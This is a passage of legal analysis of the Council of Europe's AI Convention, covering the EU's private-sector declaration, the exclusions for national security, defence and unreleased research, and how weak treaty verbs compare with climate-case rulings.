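The wider reading, that the EU promised to apply Chapters II to VI and named the Act as its means, seems better because Article 3 offers only two routes and the EU used the wording of the one that covers all five chapters. If the Act fell below what those chapters require, the EU could not use its own law as an excuse, and would have to fill the gap with other law or be in breach.

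Even so, the wider reading covers very little because the chapters contain few specific requirements, as several of the 2026 amendments show.

- The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They must now only take measures to "support the development" of it, with no guaranteed level. The treaty's own article on digital skills asks Parties only to encourage and promote them, so the looser rule still meets it.
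- Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some product features out of the high-risk category. The treaty has no list of high-risk systems against which to measure the change.
- The Act now also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The treaty did not require this, since Article 16 obliges Parties only to assess whether they need bans.

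The delay is a harder case because the Act's high-risk rules will not apply for another 16 months to the bank that refuses loans, although Article 16 of the treaty calls for measures to identify and reduce such risks. The EU could answer that its data protection and anti-discrimination laws already apply to the bank, that the treaty sets no deadline for a Party's measures, and that the treaty is not yet in force because it is still four ratifications short. The treaty can no longer take effect before 2027, so the EU's first report, due within two years of becoming a Party, could wait until 2029, after both postponed dates have passed.

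A less prominent provision may matter more. It lets a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new dates keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A scoring system launched in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Developers revise most AI products often, which should limit the effect, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid significant changes. The treaty has no matching exception for older systems, so another Party could reasonably ask about them.

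Other EU law on which the declaration relies may also change. The EU's answer about the bank relies partly on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the European Commission's wider package would amend that regulation too. Those amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026.

The EU could also settle any argument by amending its declaration, which Article 3 lets Parties do at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose the lighter route to do more as their regulation of companies developed, but nothing in the text stops a Party from moving from the fuller route to the lighter one. If the EU did so, only the duty to address risks would remain. The EU is unlikely to switch while the AI Act exists, because it would gain little. The option could matter more for a smaller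 state after a change of government.

### The criticism and the reply

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, has to give its opinion on a draft treaty before the Committee of Ministers adopts it. It approved its opinion on this treaty unanimously in April 2024. In *PACE welcomes draft convention on AI and human rights*, the Assembly welcomed the treaty but called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole", since private companies develop and run many AI systems. It urged every member state to choose the fuller route. On paper, the EU's declaration commits 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members to that route, and Norway would make 28.

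The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which observed the talks, went further, objecting that a government could meet its duty with non-binding rules. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". Her phrase overstates the problem for European companies, given the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. It is more accurate for companies in the United States, which is outside the court's jurisdiction and home to most of the largest developers.

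Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter in which civil society groups told the American Secretary of State that, if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to "sacrifice safeguards". Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a similar arrangement, a conditional opt-out for the minority of states that needed one. She did not propose an amendment, because she thought reopening the talks was unrealistic.

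The negotiators replied that an opt-out would have cost them signatories. Given the threats of January 2024, this is a convincing defence against the EU's version, since a temporary exemption would have committed the United States to regulating its companies in a few years. It is less convincing against a permanent opt-out combined with a duty to address risks, which would have given the United States the same legal obligations as the final text. The main difference would have been the embarrassment of announcing an exemption, and it is impossible to know whether that alone would have kept the United States from signing.

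The default also affects other countries whose governments have no strong view on AI companies. Under an opt-out, they would have accepted the full duties by ratifying. Instead, they have to opt in, and one of the two individual states that have made declarations so far did not.

Governments sometimes accept treaty duties that concern companies. The United States, for example, has ratified both the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires its Parties to make companies liable for certain offences, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to inspection.

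## Security, defence and unreleased research: what the convention leaves out

Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's AI Convention lets each Party choose how far the treaty applies to private companies. Whichever choice a Party makes, the next three paragraphs of the article exclude national security, research on unreleased systems, and national defence from the treaty's duties. Each of these exclusions, or carve-outs, is worded differently.

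| Paragraph | What it leaves out | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2), national security | A Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | "with the understanding that" the activities are "consistent with applicable international law" and respect the Party's "democratic institutions and processes" |
| 3(3), research | The treaty "shall not apply to research and development activities" on AI systems "not yet made available for use" | The treaty still covers "testing or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
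| 3(4), defence | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." | None |

The security paragraph is optional, so a Party may apply the treaty to its security services or keep them outside it. The defence paragraph applies automatically and without conditions. A Party can regulate its army's AI systems as strictly as it likes under national law, but if it stopped, no other Party could complain under this treaty. The research paragraph also applies automatically, but only while a system stays unreleased and nobody tests it in a risky way.

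Suppose a security service uses an AI system to pick out airline passengers for questioning. The treaty would ordinarily require the state to adopt measures to assess the system's effect on human rights (Article 16), document enough for a passenger to contest a decision (Article 14), and give an independent body oversight (Article 26). Article 3(2) exempts the state from all three duties. Older laws, such as the ban on discrimination, still apply.

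The convention's national security exclusion depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out. The treaty covers a police force that uses software to look for stolen passports, but not a private contractor working for the security service. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report keeps ordinary law enforcement in scope, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are "at stake". The treaty also covers a dual-use system when it is used for other purposes. The rule is fairly clear, but a passenger who is questioned has no way to find out which purpose led to the questioning.

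### How the security exclusion arose

The first published draft, in June 2022, excluded only national defence. It treated national security more narrowly, as a ground for restricting some transparency rights. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collects the comments that governments and observers sent in that summer. Japan asked what "national defence" meant next to the broader term "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sort AI systems by purpose at the design stage, because the technology is generally dual-use. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, praised the draft for having fewer exceptions than the planned AI Act.

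In Hoxtell's account, the fight over the AI Act then decided the question for the treaty. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military purposes but did not mention national security. EU governments insisted on leaving out security and intelligence work as well, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The final Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. During that argument the Commission was unsure what it could offer in the treaty talks. Its position became clear afterwards because the governments gave it no mandate to include national security in the treaty.

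American officials wanted the treaty to cover security. They told other delegations that any government might one day join, and that covering security would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted limits on how their security services used AI. They also argued that if the treaty was to set a worldwide norm, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

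The point about keeping countries out was fairly weak, because under Article 31 a state that took no part in the talks can join only by invitation, and every existing Party must consent. The point about norms was stronger, because a government that uses AI against its critics will usually call them a threat to national security. The treaty's preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices", but Article 3(2) lets each Party exclude national security, the field where much of that surveillance happens.

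The United States could also take this position without leaving its security agencies unregulated, since its president can regulate them without Congress. In October 2024, a month after the United States signed the treaty, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and an accompanying framework banned some uses.

By December 2023 the published Council of Europe draft contained four rival versions of the clause.

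| Version | What a Party could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the treaty to AI systems used "to protect essential national security interests", including foreign intelligence | "if" the activities respect international law and democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Much the same, for activities that "seek to protect" an essential interest | "if" the activities respect international law |
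| Option B | Take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security | Measures "consistent with" its international obligations |
| Option C | Restrict particular provisions where "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | "if" the activities respect international law |
| Final text | Not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" its security interests | "with the understanding that" they respect international law and democratic institutions |

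The final text follows Option A but is looser. It drops the word "essential", requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting security, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". However, negotiators rejected Option B, the most permissive version, which would have let each state decide for itself what was necessary.

The drafts suggest that civil society won less than Hoxtell claims in crediting it with the proviso on international law and democratic institutions. All four options from December 2023 already referred to international human rights law, and Option A also mentioned democratic institutions. Observers may have secured those words earlier or helped to keep them in, but the proviso was weaker after the last round than before it.

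The Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations (CINGO) was an observer in the talks. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* instead proposed either leaving national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it case by case, or treating it as a ground for restricting particular rights, by law and only where necessary and proportionate. According to ECNL, the legal organisation that represented the conference in the talks, seven other groups endorsed the statement, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

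In April 2024, after the negotiators had finished, Ævarsdóttir's report to the Parliamentary Assembly proposed replacing Article 3(2) with a clause close to Option C. The clause would have let a Party restrict the treaty only where this was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests", and the separate exclusion for defence would have been removed. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

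### What the proviso is worth

If "with the understanding that" sets a condition, a security service that breaks human rights law loses the exemption, and the whole treaty applies to what it did. Its government would then also have to answer for any missing risk assessment or records. If the phrase only states what the Parties expect of each other, the exemption still applies despite the violation, and the government answers only under the human rights treaty it broke.

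The drafting history favours the weaker reading, because the negotiators could have used "if" and chose other wording. The Explanatory Report gives some support to the stronger reading. It states that security activities "must nevertheless be conducted" in line with international obligations, and that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But it adds that this last requirement applies only as far as a Party's existing obligations contain it.

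That qualification matters because Parties have different obligations. Members of the Council of Europe answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which reviews the conduct of security services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it found that British bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. Babická and Giacomin point out, though, that the court has been inconsistent in how much discretion it gives governments in security cases.

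The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are outside that court's jurisdiction, but all four have ratified the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and allows some restrictions for national security. The United States, however, has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its actions outside its own territory, where most foreign intelligence work takes place. On that view, "applicable international law" would place very few privacy limits on an American agency listening to calls abroad, so the proviso would add little.

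The case for leaving security out is mostly practical. EU governments would not give up control of their intelligence services, and the exclusion let the EU ratify alone. The Council of the European Union reasoned that the treaty largely overlaps with the AI Act and so falls within the EU's exclusive powers. A treaty covering intelligence services would very probably have fallen outside those powers, and all 27 member states would probably have had to ratify it too. The EU's ratification, the only one so far, might then still be years away.

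Secrecy is another reason, since a security service cannot tell a suspect that an algorithm has flagged them, or publish how the algorithm works. This justifies exceptions to particular duties, such as notifying the people affected, but it is a poor reason to drop the duty to assess risks, which an agency can do in secret. Ævarsdóttir gives a counterexample from the same organisation. The protocol that modernises its data protection convention covers data processing for national security and allows exceptions to some rules.

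Human rights law still applies to the excluded activities, so, as defenders of the exclusion can also point out, people lose no protection they had before. But the same could be said of the activities the treaty does cover. According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty creates no new human rights and exists to help states apply existing ones to AI, a point CINGO made against the exclusion. If the treaty's procedures are worth having for welfare offices and police forces, it is hard to see why a security service, with more intrusive powers and less public scrutiny, needs them less.

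### The instruction to stay silent

When EU governments approved ratification in the Council in April 2026, they also told the Commission that in the Conference of the Parties it should "refrain from discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to national security. The instruction is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a decision, and uses the word "should". The Commission is unlikely to defy it, because the Council must approve EU positions on formal decisions and wants a say in all other EU positions.

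The Council's recital also describes security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". This overstates Article 3(2), which lets a Party leave them out but presupposes that its security agencies respect human rights law. A Party could therefore properly ask whether another Party's agencies were doing so, whereas the Council's description would leave the Parties nothing to discuss.

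The EU's position makes that question almost impossible to put to a European government. France, for example, is not a Party. The EU is, but it does not run the French intelligence services and has told its negotiators not to discuss them. Each member state may send one representative with the Commission, but as part of the EU's delegation. A complaint about French surveillance would have to go to the European Court of Human Rights.

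The silence could also affect how the treaty develops. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, and over several years its recommendations might have given the proviso a definite meaning. The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If it gets them and won't discuss security, the other Parties will find it hard to agree on anything about Article 3(2).

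### Who decides whether an exclusion applies

Under a self-judging clause, the state that invokes an exemption decides whether it applies. Article 3(2) is not explicitly self-judging. It has no wording like "that it determines are necessary", and the negotiators dropped the option that included such wording. A court could conclude that whether an activity relates to national security is a question of fact that an outsider can examine.

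The dropped option is only modest evidence for this, because governments' positions are still confidential, as Stoyanova confirmed with the committee's secretariat in 2025. Governments may have rejected self-judging, or they may have thought the final wording gave them the same freedom.

In practice, each Party will decide for itself whether a system falls under the exclusion. Under Article 29, Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no court has automatic jurisdiction. A Party need not announce that it is using the exclusion. Article 24 requires it to report to the Conference on how it has applied the treaty to public bodies and companies, but not to list what it has left out, so other Parties may never learn that a particular system is outside the treaty.

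Trade law has the opposite combination. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The phrase "which it considers" seems to let the state judge for itself, but World Trade Organization panels hear disputes whether or not the accused state agrees.

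One of those panels ruled on the clause in 2019, in *Russia: Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking freight crossing its territory to Central Asia. Russia answered that only Russia could judge its own security needs, and the United States, though not a party to the case, read the clause the same way. The panel disagreed and examined for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations. It found one in the conflict that had begun in 2014. It let Russia define its essential interests, as long as it did so in good faith, and checked only that the blockade was a plausible way to protect them. The panel found that it was, so Russia won the case.

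The case shows that a tribunal can review even an openly self-judging clause, though lightly. But review has limits against a powerful state. In 2022 other panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify under Article XXI. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to an appellate body that had no members to hear the case.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them. These states may still use nuclear material for military purposes other than explosives, mainly to power submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state withdraw that material from inspection, but only through a set procedure that includes advance notice.

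1. The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use.
2. It undertakes not to use the material for nuclear weapons while inspections are suspended.
3. The two sides agree an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the exemption lasts.
4. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
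5. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, has been negotiating such an arrangement.

Paragraph 14 lets a state keep its military secrets, but the agency knows that an exemption exists and how much material it covers. Article 3(2) requires no such disclosure. A Party could probably disclose how many AI systems its security services exempt, and under which law, without harming its security. However, a count of exempt AI systems would be much less reliable than a count of fuel, because uranium can be weighed, while software is easy to copy, rename or put to a new purpose.

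The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand an inspection of a suspect site in another. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has no general right to refuse. The US Congress created such a right in the 1998 law that implements the treaty. The president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

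This power is purely self-judging, but it exists only in American law. If a president used it to refuse an inspection that the treaty required, the United States would still be in breach, and other members could call out the breach and respond to it. A Party that relies on Article 3(2) of the AI Convention does not breach the convention, as long as its activity does relate to national security. An exemption in a treaty therefore protects a government more than the same exemption in its own law, and leaves the other Parties with less recourse.

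### National defence

The drafters took the defence exclusion almost word for word from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts matters of national defence outside the organisation's work. This origin is the best argument for the exclusion, since the organisation's members had never given it a role in military affairs. Other forums were also already discussing military AI, including the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

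The International Commission of Jurists opposed the exclusion as early as 2022. It accepted that the Council of Europe has no competence over defence, but argued that the Council's human rights rules still apply to armies. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the European Convention did not otherwise apply then. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on complaints by Dutch soldiers about military discipline and on killings of civilians by British soldiers in Iraq. Although the Council's statute limits what it may do, a treaty made there still binds soldiers.

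The Commission also objected that military technology often finds later, sometimes unexpected, civilian uses. The final text partly addresses this. Its exclusion covers matters of defence, so it no longer applies once a hospital takes over a system from the army. But the hospital would still inherit a system that nobody had to assess or document while the army was building it.

Earlier drafts excluded AI systems "used for purposes" of national defence. The final wording, "matters relating to national defence", could exclude more. An army that uses AI to screen recruits or calculate pensions might claim that these are defence matters. Babická and Giacomin interpret the same phrase in the Council of Europe's statute as covering subjects such as weapons, alliances, military spending and the conduct of operations. On that narrower reading, the treaty would still cover recruitment software, since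 an army that unfairly rejects women is acting as any employer might. The Explanatory Report doesn't settle the point, noting only that international law still covers AI in national defence.

The boundary between defence and security matters too, because only the security paragraph has a proviso. Neither the treaty nor the Report defines the two terms, and Japan's 2022 question about them never got a public answer. In the United States, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Department of Defense. A government organised this way could call its surveillance a defence matter and avoid even the expectation that the surveillance respects human rights. Its other treaties would still bind it, so it would gain little in law, but other Parties would lose their only ground in this treaty for raising the subject.

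### Research and models used in-house

The dispute over Article 3(3) began on a much smaller scale. Civil society groups wanted duties across a system's whole life, and some asked for compulsory human rights assessments at the design stage. According to Hoxtell, governments resisted because they feared that detailed rules would hold back research and believed that harm to people's rights arises when someone uses a system. A university that trains a small model and then discards it affects nobody, and assessing every such experiment would create a lot of paperwork.

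Babická and Giacomin object that without any check during development, companies can build systems that violate human rights from the start. The Explanatory Report offers a reasonable answer for products that reach the market: once systems become available, they must in principle comply with the treaty "including in regard to their design and development". If a developer trains a recruitment tool on biased data, the exclusion protects it only until release. A careful developer would therefore assess and document its work from the beginning.

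The exception for testing covers some harm that occurs before release. A company that tries out face recognition on shoppers, or an unfinished medical chatbot on real patients, is testing in a way that could interfere with their rights. Other cases are harder because the treaty does not explain how to identify a risky test, and usually only the person running it knows about it. The rule is also partly circular, since a developer has to assess a test's risk to learn whether the duty to assess risk applies.

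The exception may not cover training. Collecting personal data about millions of people to train a model can interfere with their privacy even if nobody releases the model. But the exception is for "testing or similar activities", and collecting data is not much like testing. The Report adds that excluded research should still respect human rights, domestic law and recognised ethical standards. In Europe, data protection law fills much of this gap.

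The exclusion for unreleased research matters most for frontier models. Their developers often use a new model internally, for example to write software or run experiments, before releasing it. Whether the convention applies during that period depends on what "made available for use" means.

On a broad reading, the model is available as soon as the company's own staff can use it for real work, which ends the exclusion. On a narrow reading, it becomes available only when someone outside the company receives it. The Explanatory Report slightly supports the narrow reading, because its list of stages in a system's life pairs "making the systems available for use" with "supply". The broad reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's aim of covering the whole life of a system. The AI Act is clearer on this point, since its definition of putting a system into service includes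 supplying it for the developer's own use.

If the narrow reading is right, the treaty covers an unreleased model only through the testing exception, which is poorly suited to internal use. In December 2023, one option excluded research unless developers "tested or otherwise used" a system in ways that could interfere with rights. That wording would have covered a model that a company used in-house for risky work. The final text uses "testing or similar activities" instead, and a government could argue that months of routine coding are neither. It could also argue that writing software inside a company does not obviously threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The case for applying the treaty would be much stronger for a model that found security flaws in other people's systems or worked on the company's own safety controls.

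This matters only for developers that the treaty covers. A frontier developer is usually a private company acting on its own behalf, so the fuller duties apply only if its government has chosen to extend them. Where the research exclusion applies, the government does not have even the basic duty to address risks from private companies for that activity, because Article 3(3) excludes it from the whole treaty.

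Two provisions still apply to research covered by the exclusion. Article 13 calls on Parties to set up supervised environments for testing AI, "as appropriate". Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange relevant information, also "as appropriate", about effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". A government that learned of a serious danger in an unreleased model would therefore have some duty to tell the other Parties. But the treaty does not require any Party to make a developer report such a danger while the model remains within the research exclusion, so the government might never learn of it.

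## Vague duties and what a court can do with them

Where the AI Convention does apply, the strength of each duty depends on its verb and qualifiers. Under Article 15(1), a Party "shall ensure" that people have effective safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. Under Article 15(2), it "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Suppose a welfare office uses software that wrongly cuts off benefits and a chatbot that poses as a caseworker. If nobody can challenge the cuts, the government is in breach even if it told the office to allow appeals. But it could argue that it met its duty on the chatbot by telling the office to notify users.

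### From "ensure" to "as appropriate"

The formulas in the Council of Europe treaty run roughly in this order, strongest first.

| Formula | Where it appears | What a Party owes |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Article 15(1), procedural safeguards | The result itself |
| "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Articles 4 (human rights), 8 (transparency), 9 (accountability), 11 (privacy), 14 (remedies) | Measures capable of producing the result |
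| "measures with a view to ensuring" | Article 10(1), equality | Measures aimed at the result |
| "measures that seek to ensure" | Articles 5(1) (democratic institutions), 16(3) (harmful impacts) | Measures that attempt the result |
| "shall seek to ensure" | Articles 15(2) (notice), 19 (public consultation) | An effort, in whatever form |
| "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Article 12, reliability | Some encouragement, where the Party sees a need |
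| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Article 13, test environments | Probably nothing enforceable |

Lawyers could argue over the order of the middle rows, but the top and bottom rows are far apart. The wording also changes what a complainant has to prove. Under a duty "to ensure", a complainant can start from a bad outcome and ask why the measures failed to prevent it, whereas under a duty to "seek to ensure", they have to show that the government was not really trying.

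The position of the word "appropriate" matters too. A Party that must take "appropriate measures" has to do something, and others can ask whether it did enough, whereas a Party that must take measures "as appropriate" can argue that the situation called for none.

Other qualifiers limit when a duty applies. Articles 14 and 15 require records and safeguards only for systems that could "significantly" affect human rights, and each Party decides which systems those are, according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Stoyanova objects that human rights law normally has no such threshold. Even a minor invasion of privacy by a government gives the person a right to a remedy, though perhaps a simpler one.

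Even the stronger formulas do not guarantee that nobody comes to harm. The Explanatory Report describes the duty to protect human rights in Article 4 as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Stoyanova finds this confusing, because courts do not hold a state in breach of human rights law simply because harm occurred. They ask whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have reduced it, and could reasonably have been expected to act. Lawyers call this duty to take reasonable measures against harm "due diligence". Stoyanova suspects that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding Article 4 should be.

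### "Adopt or maintain"

The phrase "adopt or maintain" replaced stricter wording. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January, required each Party to take "the necessary measures in its domestic legislation". By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had changed this to a duty to "maintain and take" measures in the "domestic legal system". Article 1(2) of the final text requires Parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Negotiators had removed the need for legislation and replaced "and" with "or".

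The Explanatory Report accepts existing law, guidance and circulars, and it allows appropriate administrative measures to count wherever the treaty mentions "measures". A ministry could therefore try to meet the transparency duty in Article 8 with a circular telling welfare offices to explain their software. But a minister can withdraw a circular without asking parliament, and a benefit claimant may be unable to rely on it in court.

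The phrase sensibly avoids duplicate laws. If a country's discrimination law already forbids employers to reject applicants for being women, it covers employers who do so with software, and a second law would add little. But the Report says that, under Article 4, Parties should review their existing rules and ensure that they are "sufficient and effective" for AI. A government that cites a statute from the 1990s should still be able to show that it works when decisions are made by a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

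### Three clauses, three drafts

Negotiators rewrote the clauses on reliability, risk management and bans several times. The table compares the January 2023 draft, the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft and the final text.

| Clause | January 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Ensure" that adequate safety, security and robustness requirements are in place | Measures to "ensure" such requirements or, if the words in brackets stayed, to "promote" reliability and safety | "Take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems |
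| Risk management | Give guidance, and "ensure" that developers and users apply safeguards and keep records | Take measures that "require" monitoring, records and sufficient safeguards | "Adopt or maintain" measures that include monitoring and documentation |
| Bans | "Provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban | "Put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, ban or other measures | "Assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other measures |

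The reliability duty was weakened the most. Under the January 2023 draft, a government with no safety requirements for AI would have been in breach. Under the final Article 12, a Party's measures "could include" requirements but need not. The words safety, robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity have moved to the Explanatory Report, which also recommends that developers make systems "secure and safe by design". The final article covers a system's whole life, including its operation after release, more clearly than the January draft did. It also adds the aim of promoting "trust in [systems'] outputs". A government could pursue that aim with an advertising campaign, which would not make systems more reliable and might do harm if they did not deserve the trust.

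The changes to risk management are more mixed. The main duty in the January draft was only to give developers and users "effective guidance". The next article was much stronger, requiring each Party to ensure that developers and users applied "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures" and kept records. The July draft merged these ideas into one list, which the December draft repeated. Under that list, Parties would have had to require safeguards and, where appropriate, make developers publish what they were doing about risks.

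Article 16 keeps much of that list but drops the publication requirement and the word "sufficient". It also no longer tells Parties to consider how long a harm would last or whether it would be reversible, although the Explanatory Report still does. This weakens the article for frontier models, whose worst harms could be irreversible. But Article 16 also calls for testing, where appropriate, whenever a system is significantly modified, while the December draft mentioned testing only before first use.

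The article also became stronger after the negotiators had finished. In the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which governments sent to the Parliamentary Assembly that March, measures "should" include monitoring and documentation. The final text omits "should", so "shall" applies to the list. The public documents do not explain the change, which may have been legal editing. One such verb can decide whether a state joins a treaty. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, the United States refused to accept a late text under which rich countries "shall" lead in cutting emissions, and the organisers changed the word to "should" as a correction.

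It is still unclear who has to assess what. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party may carry out the assessment at the "regulatory level", by sorting AI systems into risk categories, or leave it to the organisations that build and use them. A government could cite this to argue that it had assessed welfare software as a class and need not make any office examine its own system. The text of Article 16 supports the opposite reading, since the measures must apply "iteratively" throughout the life of "the artificial intelligence system" and include documentation of its risks. That is specific enough to support a complaint against a government if, for example, one of its agencies had used a system for three years and had no record of its risks.

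But other parties might never hear about the missing records. The December draft had a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers, which was gone by March. The final treaty does not protect an engineer who reports that a risk assessment is fabricated, so any protection must come from national law.

Negotiators began weakening the provisions on bans earlier. The first draft, of June 2022, banned some systems outright and banned others, fully or partially, if nothing else could reduce an unacceptable risk. Stoyanova found that these categories disappeared very early, for reasons that remain confidential. From January 2023 the drafts required only that a Party have the legal means to impose a ban. Under those drafts, a country would have been in breach if its regulators had no power to stop, say, emotion recognition in schools.

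Article 16(4) only requires a Party to "assess the need" for a ban or other measures, and only for uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report confirms that each Party decides what is incompatible and whether a ban is the right response, so the clause is close to self-judging. A government has no duty to assess anything unless it finds a use incompatible. Even then it may choose a milder measure than a ban, though its other human rights treaties would still limit what it could allow.

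The weaker clause can be defended on the grounds that governments disagree about which uses are intolerable and the EU already has its own list of prohibited practices. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a summary by an AI policy research group, reports that the Parliamentary Assembly had wanted a stronger treaty but accepted that differences between legal traditions had led to general and abstract provisions. But those differences do not fully explain the weaker clause. Every country has some way of prohibiting dangerous products, so most could probably have complied with the January wording.

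### Why abstraction may not matter

Stoyanova agrees that the drafts lowered the level of protection, but she rejects the inference that an abstract duty must be weak. Her main evidence is the AI Act, whose more detailed rules contain specific exceptions that lawyers can use. A system used in a sensitive field such as asylum can avoid the Act's high-risk label if it poses no significant risk. It can qualify, for example, by performing only a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task". A supplier of software that summarises asylum claims might argue that the software only does preparatory work for an official's decision, even if officials rarely read beyond the summary.

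The convention has no high-risk list, and Article 16 applies to the summarising software as soon as it has the potential to interfere with human rights. This is a good argument against the idea that precision always protects people better, but it shows only that the convention covers more systems. A supplier inside the convention's scope may find that its government demands very little, whereas one outside the Act's high-risk category knows that it has escaped particular duties.

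Stoyanova also argues that because the European Court of Human Rights draws on other Council of Europe treaties, its judgments could gradually establish what principles such as transparency require. When she wrote in 2025, the court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system. Its nearest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. The climate cases give a better idea of how far judges will go, because they began with duties at least as vague as those in the AI Convention.

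### The climate rulings

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands in 2013 for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. No treaty set that figure for the Netherlands. The court started from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, neither of which mentions the climate.

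The court derived an emissions target from those rights. It reasoned that a state must take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to people's lives, and that dangerous climate change was such a risk. Each country had to do its part, including the Netherlands, which produced a tiny share of the world's emissions. To decide what that part was, the court looked for agreement outside the European Convention. The UN's climate science panel had reported in 2007 that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to keep warming below two degrees, and successive climate conferences had repeated the range. The Dutch government had itself planned a 30 per cent cut until 2011 and could not explain why a smaller cut had become safe. The court required a cut of 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to politicians.

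The judgment led the government to close a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam years early. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. Critics argued that judges had made a decision that belonged to parliament. The Supreme Court replied that the Dutch constitution requires courts to apply the European Convention and that the state remained free to decide how to comply.

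In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had never quantified how much greenhouse gas it could still emit. Here too, the court derived fairly specific requirements from a general right, such as dated targets and regular updates. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded that the country was already doing enough, so even a binding judgment did not settle the matter quickly.

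In July 2025, the International Court of Justice interpreted the wording of the climate treaties in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. Under the Paris Agreement, states set their own emission targets and must pursue measures "with the aim of achieving" them. This wording is close to the AI Convention's "with a view to ensuring". The court unanimously rejected governments' argument that the content of the targets was up to them. It held that a target must be more ambitious than the last one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and that the state must use due diligence in pursuing it.

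The Court treated due diligence as a demanding standard that varies with a state's means. States must use the best available science, assess risks and follow relevant international standards. They must also adopt rules and enforce them, including against private companies, and a state that fails to regulate its companies' emissions can be held responsible. Under the same reasoning, a government would find it hard to defend an AI code of conduct if it never checked compliance. The Court also held that all states have a legal interest in protecting the climate, so a country need not show special harm before it complains. This would help countries bring complaints about AI risks that are spread thinly across the world, but a court would first have to accept that the AI Convention protects a similar common interest.

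An advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges did not say whether any particular state had broken the law. But the opinion gives claimants in national courts an interpretation of the law that governments will find hard to ignore.

### Nuclear disarmament

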